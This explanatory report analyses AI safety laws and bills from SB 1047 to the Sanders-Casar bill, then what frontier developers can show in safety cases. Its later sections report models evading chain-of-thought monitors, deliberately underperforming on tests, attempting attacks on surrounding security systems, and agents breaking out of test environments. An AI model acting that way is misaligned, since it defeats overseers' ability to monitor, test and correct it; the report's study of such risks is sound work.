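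The staff had doubts about one requirement. The original developer would remain responsible for its model until someone else had retrained it with nearly a third as much computing power as the bill's threshold for a new model. "It is not clear that this is possible", they wrote. According to OpenAI, a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens. A third of that is about 20 million times the amount needed to start changing a model's behavior. A company could control such retraining if it kept the model on its own servers, but not if it published the weights.

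The June 20 text also contained a drafting error that affected models with published weights. Every version of the bill required developers to be able to shut down their models. Earlier versions had limited this to copies under a developer's control, and the committee's staff said they meant to exclude other copies. But the amended definition listed "a covered model" without that limit, as Brookings pointed out. Read literally, it required developers to be able to shut down copies on other people's computers, which nobody could do. The August version fixed this with the words "controlled by a developer." For developers of open models, the error came closer to a de facto ban than "reasonable assurance" did.

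### "Reasonable care"

In August legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Calvin, a lawyer for one of its sponsors, explained that models can behave unexpectedly and that developers cannot foresee every harm. The final text required the protocol to describe protections that would satisfy the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required the developer to write the protocol before training, publish a redacted copy and send it to the attorney general. A senior officer would have to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of release and every year afterwards.

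The new wording made compliance depend on the developer's conduct rather than the result. A protocol that failed to prevent a dangerous model could still satisfy the duty if a reasonable developer would have relied on it. To judge this, a court would consider the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, how it compared with competitors' protocols, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", much like industry custom in negligence law.

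A court might have looked at similar evidence under "reasonable assurance". The June 5 text had told the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions that took account of nearly the same factors, including whether a protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of other developers. Brookings thought the change probably meant less rigor but more legal certainty, because "reasonable assurance" had probably demanded more care and confidence, while "reasonable care" had hundreds of years of precedent. thezvi, a blogger who supported the bill, also called reasonable care "a more relaxed standard" in *Guide to SB 1047*. These are predictions, since no court ever applied either phrase to a developer under SB 1047.

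The final text still prohibited a developer from making a model available if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, and this prohibition did not mention care. The final text also extended the prohibition to a company's internal use of a model for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

Changing the main phrase to "reasonable care" did not turn the whole bill into a rule about conduct. Suppose a developer ran every test that a reasonable company would run, found nothing and released its model. A month later, outside researchers showed that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer would have taken reasonable care before release, but it would probably have had to withdraw the model or add safeguards. A judge might have read "unreasonable risk" to cover only dangers that the developer knew or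 should have known about, but even then the developer would have been responsible once the researchers had told it.

### The other August amendments

The August amendments also changed the conditions for fines and injunctions. Under the June 5 text, the attorney general could seek a fine for a violation that had harmed nobody, but a court could grant an injunction only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text allowed fines only for violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat, and it set no such condition for injunctions. The largest fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million.

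Under the amended bill, the attorney general could have sought an injunction before a disaster, but would have needed strong evidence. Calvin noted that California courts already required a threat of irreparable injury before granting one. A fine did not require a critical harm, only bodily injury or property damage caused by the violation. Brookings therefore overstated the limit when it wrote that the attorney general could now sue only when critical harm was imminent or had already happened.

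Other amendments dealt more directly with complaints that compliance was impossible. Developers no longer had to name specific tests before training. Instead, they had to record the tests they had used before release, when they would have a model to examine. The bill now covered only harms that a model had caused or "materially enabled", and it excluded harms from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model, and used enough computing power, became responsible for the result. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible.

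Legislators also removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division, whose main tasks moved to an existing state agency. With so many changes in one month, it is impossible to tell how much "reasonable care" alone would have changed what developers had to do or how they reacted.

### The charge that nobody could comply

Many critics said the early versions of the bill demanded certainty. In June, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* said the limited duty exemption would require developers to "guarantee" before training that nobody could misuse their models. The bill had never used that word. By June, it did not require any developer to claim the exemption, and it stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

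The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that favors open development, made a more careful argument in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The group predicted that few if any models would ever qualify for the exemption, because retraining by experts "could introduce almost anything to the model". That was probably right for frontier models, but a model that failed to qualify became subject to the safety duties, not to a ban. The group's other main worry was that developers would be responsible for copies they could not control.

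Opponents at Caltech called it "virtually impossible" to provide the assurance they thought the bill demanded. Brookings replied that the bill already defined "reasonable assurance" when the Caltech researchers released their letter, and that their misunderstanding probably helped to get the phrase removed. If so, the definition achieved little politically. It made clear that developers did not need certainty, but it included no example of evidence that would be enough.

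Some critics also claimed that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener answered that "good faith mistakes are not perjury". Under California law, perjury requires a person to state something they know to be false, so the penalty would have applied only to lying about a model.

The bill's supporters argued that companies already did most of what it required. *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to congressional Democrats on the sponsors' website, rejected the suggestion that the tests and precautions were not yet possible, on the grounds that many leading developers had already agreed to carry them out. Imbue, an AI company that thought it might one day train a covered model, said in a letter quoted in *Support for SB 1047* that all frontier developers could "implement robust safety practices while remaining competitive". These arguments suggest that developers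 could have met the procedural duties. But a voluntary promise to run tests does not show that the results would establish an acceptable risk, which the ban on release also required.

The case for calling SB 1047 a de facto ban was strongest for frontier models with public weights. Brookings cited evidence that people could strip the safeguards from leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a future model had a truly dangerous capability, a jury might well have decided that no reasonable developer would publish its weights. Publishing them would also have been risky under ordinary negligence law. The bill would still have let the developer offer the model through its own servers, where it could keep the safeguards in place.

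### Who changed their minds

Some objections became outdated as the bill changed. The claim that developers had to prove a model harmless before training it was no longer fair after June 20, and the complaints about perjury and the Frontier Model Division no longer applied after August.

Opponents did not always follow these changes closely. On August 6, NVCA (2024), an association of venture capital investors, warned that the bill would have "severe unintended consequences that could stifle innovation". Most of that sentence matches one in the June coalition letter word for word. The June letter's first objection was to an exemption that had been removed from the bill more than six weeks before NVCA wrote.

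Other critics applied the old objection to the new phrase. In a letter asking for a veto, NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups, including the R Street Institute, wrote that developers would have to "provide 'reasonable care' that their models won't create harm". This uses "care" as if it meant "assurance". The groups acknowledged the amendments but said the basic problem was still that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, an objection that no change to the standard of assurance could have met.

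Members of Congress also remained opposed. Representative Zoe Lofgren had already complained that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination (CalChamber, 2024). On August 15, eight members of California's delegation told Governor Gavin Newsom that it was "difficult if not impossible to certify certain outcomes", a passage that NetChoice and its allies later quoted. Four days later, in a letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had brought "additional flexibility and clarity" but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The AI Alliance also still favored a veto.

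Anthropic did change its position. It had offered to support the bill if legislators amended it, and it prompted many of the August changes. In a letter to Newsom on August 21, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits now probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Brookings reports that Anthropic had asked for the limit on enforcement before harm. Because the company won several other concessions at the same time, its shift is weak evidence that developers preferred "reasonable care". OpenAI opposed the amended bill, mainly because it wanted the federal government to set such rules.

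Support for the bill did not depend on the new wording either. Earlier in August, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts had defended the version then before the Assembly. According to TIME, they stressed in a letter that the bill applied only to the largest models and that developers had already promised many of its safety measures. In a later letter, the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, academics said that they had differing views about the bill and its risks but that Newsom should sign it.

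### The veto

The Assembly passed the final text on August 28 and the Senate passed it the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He then convened an expert group on frontier models, according to Senator Wiener's office, and Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, followed in 2025.

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He thought that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest ones could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act, but he wanted rules based on evidence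 about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He did not criticize the phrase "reasonable care" or claim that developers could not meet it.

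## The standards written into AI laws and bills since SB 1047

After the veto of SB 1047, California and New York each enacted a law for frontier developers. Neither law requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Members of Congress have proposed much stricter rules, including prison sentences, but Congress has not enacted them.

The measures use four methods. A *transparency duty* requires a developer to publish or report what it does about safety. In an *audit*, an outsider checks the developer's work. Under *prior approval*, the developer needs permission before training or releasing a model. An *express ban* forbids a type of system regardless of what its developer can show. The claim that strict wording amounts to a ban applies mainly to prior approval, because only that method makes permission depend on meeting the standard.

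### California's SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

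Such a company must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". It must describe how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before release or extensive internal use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind.

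The statute sets no limit on acceptable catastrophic risk and no required degree of proof. Each company chooses its own, and the state can then enforce what the company wrote. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that could help amateurs make a biological weapon until outside experts have tested its safeguards, while a rival promises only to "consider" expert advice. If both release such a model without that testing, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. A company can also loosen its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

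SB 53 applies something like a reasonable care standard to developers' honesty about catastrophic risk. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

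### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature went further when it passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The final text of SB 1047 contained nearly the same ban. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

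Under this ban, no office would have reviewed or approved a model before release. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general would have had to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable, so the state would have lost if the evidence was inconclusive.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that legislators would pass the following year. The text she signed still required developers to put safeguards against unreasonable risk in place before deployment, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The amendment, which she signed in March 2026, removed the prohibition. It also removed a yearly independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the prohibition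 never took effect.

The deletion does not show that developers were unable to meet the test. The amendment brought New York closer to California, which had neither the ban nor the audit, and even a company confident of passing would have preferred one set of rules to two.

The remaining duties mostly concern disclosure. Large developers must maintain a safety framework and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Only the attorney general can sue over violations, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education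 (RAISE)*.

New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The office could make the disclosures more demanding, but it would have trouble restoring a ban on release that legislators deliberately removed.

New York's law, like California's, covers only "foreseeable" and "material" risks. Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Cybersecurity Law Report that these words let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable, so they would not have to "catastrophize". Developers therefore have the most discretion over risks for which there is the least evidence. A company that has never tested for a danger could find it easier to call it unforeseeable than a company that has. The 2026 incidents in which AI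 agents broke out of test environments have made it harder to call at least one kind of risk unforeseeable.

### Outside auditors

Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside auditors, which New York had decided to do without. The value of such an audit depends on what the auditor gives an opinion about. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, much as a financial auditor checks records against invoices. Whether those tests were good enough to detect a dangerous capability is a scientific question on which experts still disagree. An auditor could therefore give reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that financial auditors use, that a developer followed its protocol without establishing that its model is safe.

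California's SB 813 and AB 1405 also began as proposals about private evaluators. Senator Jerry McNerney's original 2025 version of SB 813 would have had private organizations certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection when injured people sued them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 began as a plan for AI auditors to enroll with the state and for the public to report auditors' misconduct.

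Certification of the kind McNerney first proposed differs from prior approval because a developer can release a model without it. But a certifier with low standards could have helped a careless developer win a negligence case, so the rules for choosing certifiers would have mattered more than the certificate's wording.

### Acceptable risk in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers more models than the American laws. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, but the Act does not specify how much risk may remain.

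The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter must write criteria for deciding whether each systemic risk is acceptable. The criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, usually based on what the model can do, and a safety margin that allows for the limits of the tests and safeguards. A signatory may go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, it must act, for example by restricting the model or keeping it off the market.

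This is close to a rule of demonstrated safety, except that the developer sets the test and judges whether the model passes. Inconclusive evidence is supposed to count against release, because greater uncertainty calls for a wider safety margin. But the developer, which is under commercial pressure, decides how uncertain the evidence is. It has to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of release, but can release the model without waiting for the office to agree.

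The Commission can check that judgment afterwards. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to it, so it must show by other means that it complies.

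### The Senate's 2024 veto bill

In December 2024, five senators from both parties, led by Mitt Romney, introduced S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024). The bill would have created a review office in the Commerce Department. Its text describes something closer to a veto than a licensing system, though it is often called a licensing bill.

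The office would design a test of whether a model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A developer that wanted to release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would run the test and submit the results. The under secretary of commerce in charge could then start a review and would have to finish it within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice. The under secretary could prohibit release after determining that the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security.

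The official therefore had to reach a conclusion before stopping anything. The penalties for unlawful release applied to models that the official had prohibited, and no clause treated the official's silence as a refusal. The text did not expressly require developers to wait for a review to end, though it let the secretary of commerce set timelines by regulation. This resembles the 1938 drug law, under which a company could start selling if the FDA did not object in time. Unlike an understaffed licensing agency, an understaffed office would have let models through instead of holding them back.

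The bill does not define "insufficiently mitigated." The office would have given the term meaning by writing standard rubrics for judging test results, which it could have made lenient or nearly impossible to satisfy.

The bill did require the office to measure risk against what a person could do without access to any model the bill covered, so a developer could not have excused a dangerous model by pointing to an equally dangerous covered rival. Models below the computing threshold would still have counted toward the baseline.

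A developer that was refused was entitled to an explanation. It could ask for another review, which the office had 90 days to finish, and could ask the secretary to reconsider, which could take another 90 days. Together with the original review, these steps could take about nine months, which is most of the commercial life of a frontier model. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to 10 years in prison, and other violations could cost $1 million a day. The bill expired when that Congress ended two weeks later.

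### Compulsory tests without a passing grade

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing instead of a veto. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would test advanced AI systems and collect data on how likely dangerous incidents are. Developers would have to take part and hand over internal material such as code, training data and model weights, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Anyone who deployed a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

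The bill does not require a passing result, so a developer could cooperate fully, learn that its model gives expert help with a chemical weapon, and release it anyway without violating the bill. In a later negligence case, however, a written warning from a government laboratory would make it hard for the company to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. The sponsors also wanted the test results to help Congress design permanent rules, so the bill would mainly produce evidence for a later approval law to use.

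Developers can meet this condition because they control whether they cooperate. It could work as a temporary ban only if the department were too slow to test the models that companies offered it.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), which concentrates on safeguards. Its defined terms include "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" and "independent verification organization", according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

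Read literally, the first term describes how good the safeguards are, not how much risk is left. Safeguards that block 99 percent of dangerous requests might count as acceptable because they are the best available, even if the remaining 1 percent pose a serious threat. How strict the phrase is depends on how it is defined and who applies it.

That same month President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Because the process is voluntary, the order contains no standard that could stop a release.

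### A moratorium that only Congress could end

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in March 2026. The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes further laws. One of these would have to require the federal government to review and approve AI products before release to ensure that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".

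"Safe and effective" comes from drug law, but the bill has no equivalent of that law's definitions, including no rule about which studies count, no intended use to test against and no threshold for small risks. A later Congress would have to add these.

The moratorium also has conditions unrelated to safety. The new laws would have to prevent job losses caused by AI, share the industry's wealth, and ensure that new data centers did not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change. One of them would also have to expressly end the moratorium. A developer could not end it even with perfect evidence that its model was safe, just as a California utility could not meet the state's nuclear waste condition by spending more money. Congress could repeal the moratorium at any time without evidence of safety.

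S. 4214 restricts data center construction, so companies could keep training and releasing models in the data centers they already have. The bill would first slow the projects that need the most computing power.

### Ban, pause and approval in one bill

Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause other advanced AI and require approval once the pause ends, so calling the whole bill a "ban" obscures important differences among the three measures.

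Sanders and Casar's bill would ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, regardless of any evidence of safety. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence partly as a system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it more narrowly as AI that "exceeds" human abilities "across most domains".

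A model that equals people at many office tasks might meet the broader definition but not the narrower one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had said in early September that the company's new model, Astra, might qualify as artificial general intelligence, Axios reported. Under the broader definition, opponents could argue that the ban covered a product already on the market.

Even under an express ban, a developer would therefore have to decide how sure it was that its model fell short of superintelligence and that nobody could easily make it superintelligent. SB 1047's early drafts required a similar prediction about what others might do with a model. A careful developer would face less risk of prison, because the ban's criminal penalties apply to certain people who violate the law recklessly, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

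Development of other advanced AI would stop until a new federal regulator, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, was "up and running" and had established rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers could not shorten the pause with evidence, since it would end when officials finished their work. The pause would last longer if a president who disliked the law left the department without staff, so AI companies would have a strong reason to want the department to open.

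After the pause, companies would need authorization to develop or distribute covered models, and approval before deploying them, according to Tom's Guide. These requirements are the only part of the bill in which a standard of assurance would decide whether a developer could proceed. According to the sponsors' summary, the department would set rules that "ensure safe and secure development and deployment". The summary does not specify a tolerated level of risk or a required degree of proof, and it does not use the phrase "reasonable assurance".

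The department could read "ensure" literally, as a guarantee that no developer could give for a general-purpose model, or as allowing some risk, as similar wording did in the benzene and nuclear cases. It could write achievable tests if it wanted to license models, or keep asking for more evidence if it did not. The summary provides for an advisory board of experts, but their advice would not settle how much risk the public should accept.

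### The arguments over the Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders compared AI development to racing toward a cliff, where a driver should brake instead of easing off the gas. The sponsors argued in their press release that AI models can already hack into computers, create new viruses and automate AI research. They added that companies claim to want to slow down while investing hundreds of billions of dollars in going faster. Their case depends on one mistake being worse than the other, since a wrongful pause delays benefits but losing control of a superintelligent system might be irreversible.

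Some people inside the industry agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supported the bill because he thought superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, includes both statements. They are evidence that informed people consider the danger serious, but not that the bill would reduce it.

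One objection is that a ban in the United States would not bind China. The sponsors would make international agreements and export controls part of national policy, but other governments might refuse. If they did, the pause could end American developers' lead without preventing superintelligence. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and the Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

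The definition is another weak point. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to something unacceptable. Capabilities advance unevenly, so a model might outperform experts in mathematics and still fail at tasks a child finds easy, and two reasonable officials could count the domains differently.

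A permanent ban also gives developers no reward for solving the problem of control. TechRadar contrasts it with OpenAI's idea of gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve. Many people who want a prohibition do not want it to be permanent. Sanders's own data center bill quotes a statement backed by the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who want superintelligence prohibited until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. Evidence could one day satisfy that rule of demonstrated safety, whereas the Sanders-Casar ban would stay in place unless Congress changed the law.

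The bill remained in committee and will expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, as will the other pending federal bills. Sanders has said he will revive it in the new Congress.

### Which measures could prohibit by demanding proof

Of the measures described here, only the Sanders-Casar bill would clearly require a developer to get permission before release. S. 5616 gave an official power to refuse but let a developer proceed if the official did nothing. S. 4214 would stop construction until Congress created an approval system.

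If experts disagree about whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon, and no available test can settle the question, the developer could still release the model under most of these measures, however demanding their wording. Under the Sanders-Casar approval requirement, the developer would probably have to wait.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What the developer must do or show | If the evidence is inconclusive | Prior approval |
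|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and make no misleading statements about risk | Release is lawful if the framework allows it | No |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed in 2025 | Amended before it took effect | Not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Release goes ahead; the state must prove a violation | No |
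| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | Release is lawful if the framework allows it | No |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Assess and mitigate systemic risk; signatories must also find it acceptable | A signatory should hold back unless its safety margin covers the doubt | No; the developer decides |
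| S. 5616 | Expired in January 2025 | Run the government's test and report the results | Release goes ahead unless an official prohibits it | Official veto |
| S. 2938 (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Not enacted | Take part in government tests and hand over internal material | Release goes ahead | No; participation is enough |
| S. 4214 | Not enacted | Nothing; Congress must pass further laws | The moratorium on data centers continues | Only under a future law |
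| Sanders-Casar bill | In committee | Not build superintelligence; obtain approval for other advanced models | Approval would probably not come | Yes |

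## What frontier developers can show today, standard by standard

Whether a strict rule would stop frontier AI depends on the evidence a developer could show an official, a judge or a jury. By late 2026 the leading companies had a lot of evidence about their precautions and about how much better each new model behaved than the one before, but much less about how likely any model was to contribute to a catastrophe.

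### What the companies publish

With each major model, developers publish a *system card*, a report on what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses two levels of capability for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower level, CB-1, could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one. Anthropic put Opus 5.5 at CB-1 and released it with extra biological safeguards. The company judged that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 partly because the model shared several weaknesses with an earlier one, Mythos 5.1.

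Some results in the card are unfavorable. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its additional production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

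OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) argues for releasing Astra anyway. It offers evidence about two dangers, misuse by attackers and harmful actions that nobody asked the model to take. In tests with jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks, with production safeguards off, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

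The safety overview also reported a setback. OpenAI's monitoring systems read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes there, and less likely to include incriminating details. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly on a test, and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI pointed out that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring.

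Outsiders check some of this work. Evaluators including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examined Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). In November OpenAI agreed to let four organizations work inside the company. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions and that monitors could detect reasoning behind any such attempt. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who had supported SB 1047, welcomed the reviews but noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fell short of an earlier promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators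 the same access as employees.

### How a safety case is built

A safety case turns such test results into an argument. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and aerospace and car companies later adopted it. A developer starts with a claim, for example that offering a model through its own website does not create an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. It lists the ways a catastrophe could happen and makes a smaller claim about each. Then it gives evidence for each smaller claim and explains why the evidence supports it.

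Developers can easily report a test result without explaining why it is evidence about real-world risk. Suppose testers spend a month trying to break into a copy of a hospital's network with a model's help, and fail. This is good evidence that criminals would fail too, but only if the testers were as skilled as the criminals and had the same tools and enough time. It also matters whether the model performed as well as it could during the test.

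*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could use. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, or that it could cause one but is trustworthy enough not to. For much more powerful systems, the developer might eventually use a fourth argument, which relies on the judgment of other AI systems it has good reason to trust.

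Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, comes close to a safety case. Its argument about *misalignment*, the danger that models might pursue aims their developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere, but unnoticed by Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Another is that if a model had it, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

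A regulator would have trouble comparing these words with a numerical limit. If "very unlikely" means 1 percent and "somewhat likely" means 60 percent, there is a 0.4 percent chance that such a model exists and the safeguards would not stop it. With 0.1 percent and 80 percent, the chance is 0.02 percent, a twentieth as large. Both figures leave out the chance that the model would attempt anything catastrophic, which is even harder to estimate.

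In September, OpenAI published guidelines for its own documents. It wants staff to justify the safety of any major run of *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success, before the run continues. A second employee would look for flaws and write a "dissent report", and any senior reviewer could veto the run, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Training would pause automatically if nobody answered an urgent alert in time.

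These guidelines cover this stage of training, not release, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its work, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

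### When inability stops working as an argument

The simplest safety case is that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if someone wanted it to. A developer identifies an ability that any attacker would need, tests the model thoroughly for it and does not find it. The argument requires no assumptions about the model's intentions or the strength of its safeguards. Buhl and colleagues recognized in their first paper on the subject, in 2024, that this argument suited the models of that time better than it would suit their successors.

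Some of those successors now have the abilities in question. OpenAI cannot argue that Astra is unable to find serious security flaws, because its own testers watched it find them. Anthropic can still argue that Opus 5.5 could not replace the experts needed to make a new biological weapon, but it cannot argue that the model would be useless for making a known one.

The tests also lose their value when models complete almost all of them. A perfect score shows a model's minimum ability, but not how much more it can do. According to Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic could no longer use its usual tests in February 2026 to rule out that a model had reached its next threshold for autonomous AI research, and relied on a survey of its own employees. Mowshowitz later complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that Anthropic was going on "vibes". In November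 2026 he objected again, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, to Anthropic's treatment of one autonomy risk in a newer model. His complaint about the tests is fair, but Anthropic's engineers can see whether a model is doing their jobs, and the Opus 5.5 card reports that it is far from replacing them.

A low score can also mislead. Better prompts or tools may bring out an ability that the testers missed, and Astra underperformed without being detected, so a capable model could in principle hide one. Once a developer can no longer argue that its model lacks the ability, it has to argue that the model can be controlled or trusted. Both arguments depend on how a powerful system will behave in untested situations.

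### The assurance specialists' objections

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), who study safety-critical systems at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" without enough of the method. They object mainly that most AI safety cases begin when a model is finished. Aircraft engineers show that an engine is safe by pointing to the decisions they made during its design to reduce danger, rather than to the absence of crashes in testing, and they keep updating the case until the engine goes out of service. An AI developer that used the same method would have to explain, for example, what it left out of the training data and why.

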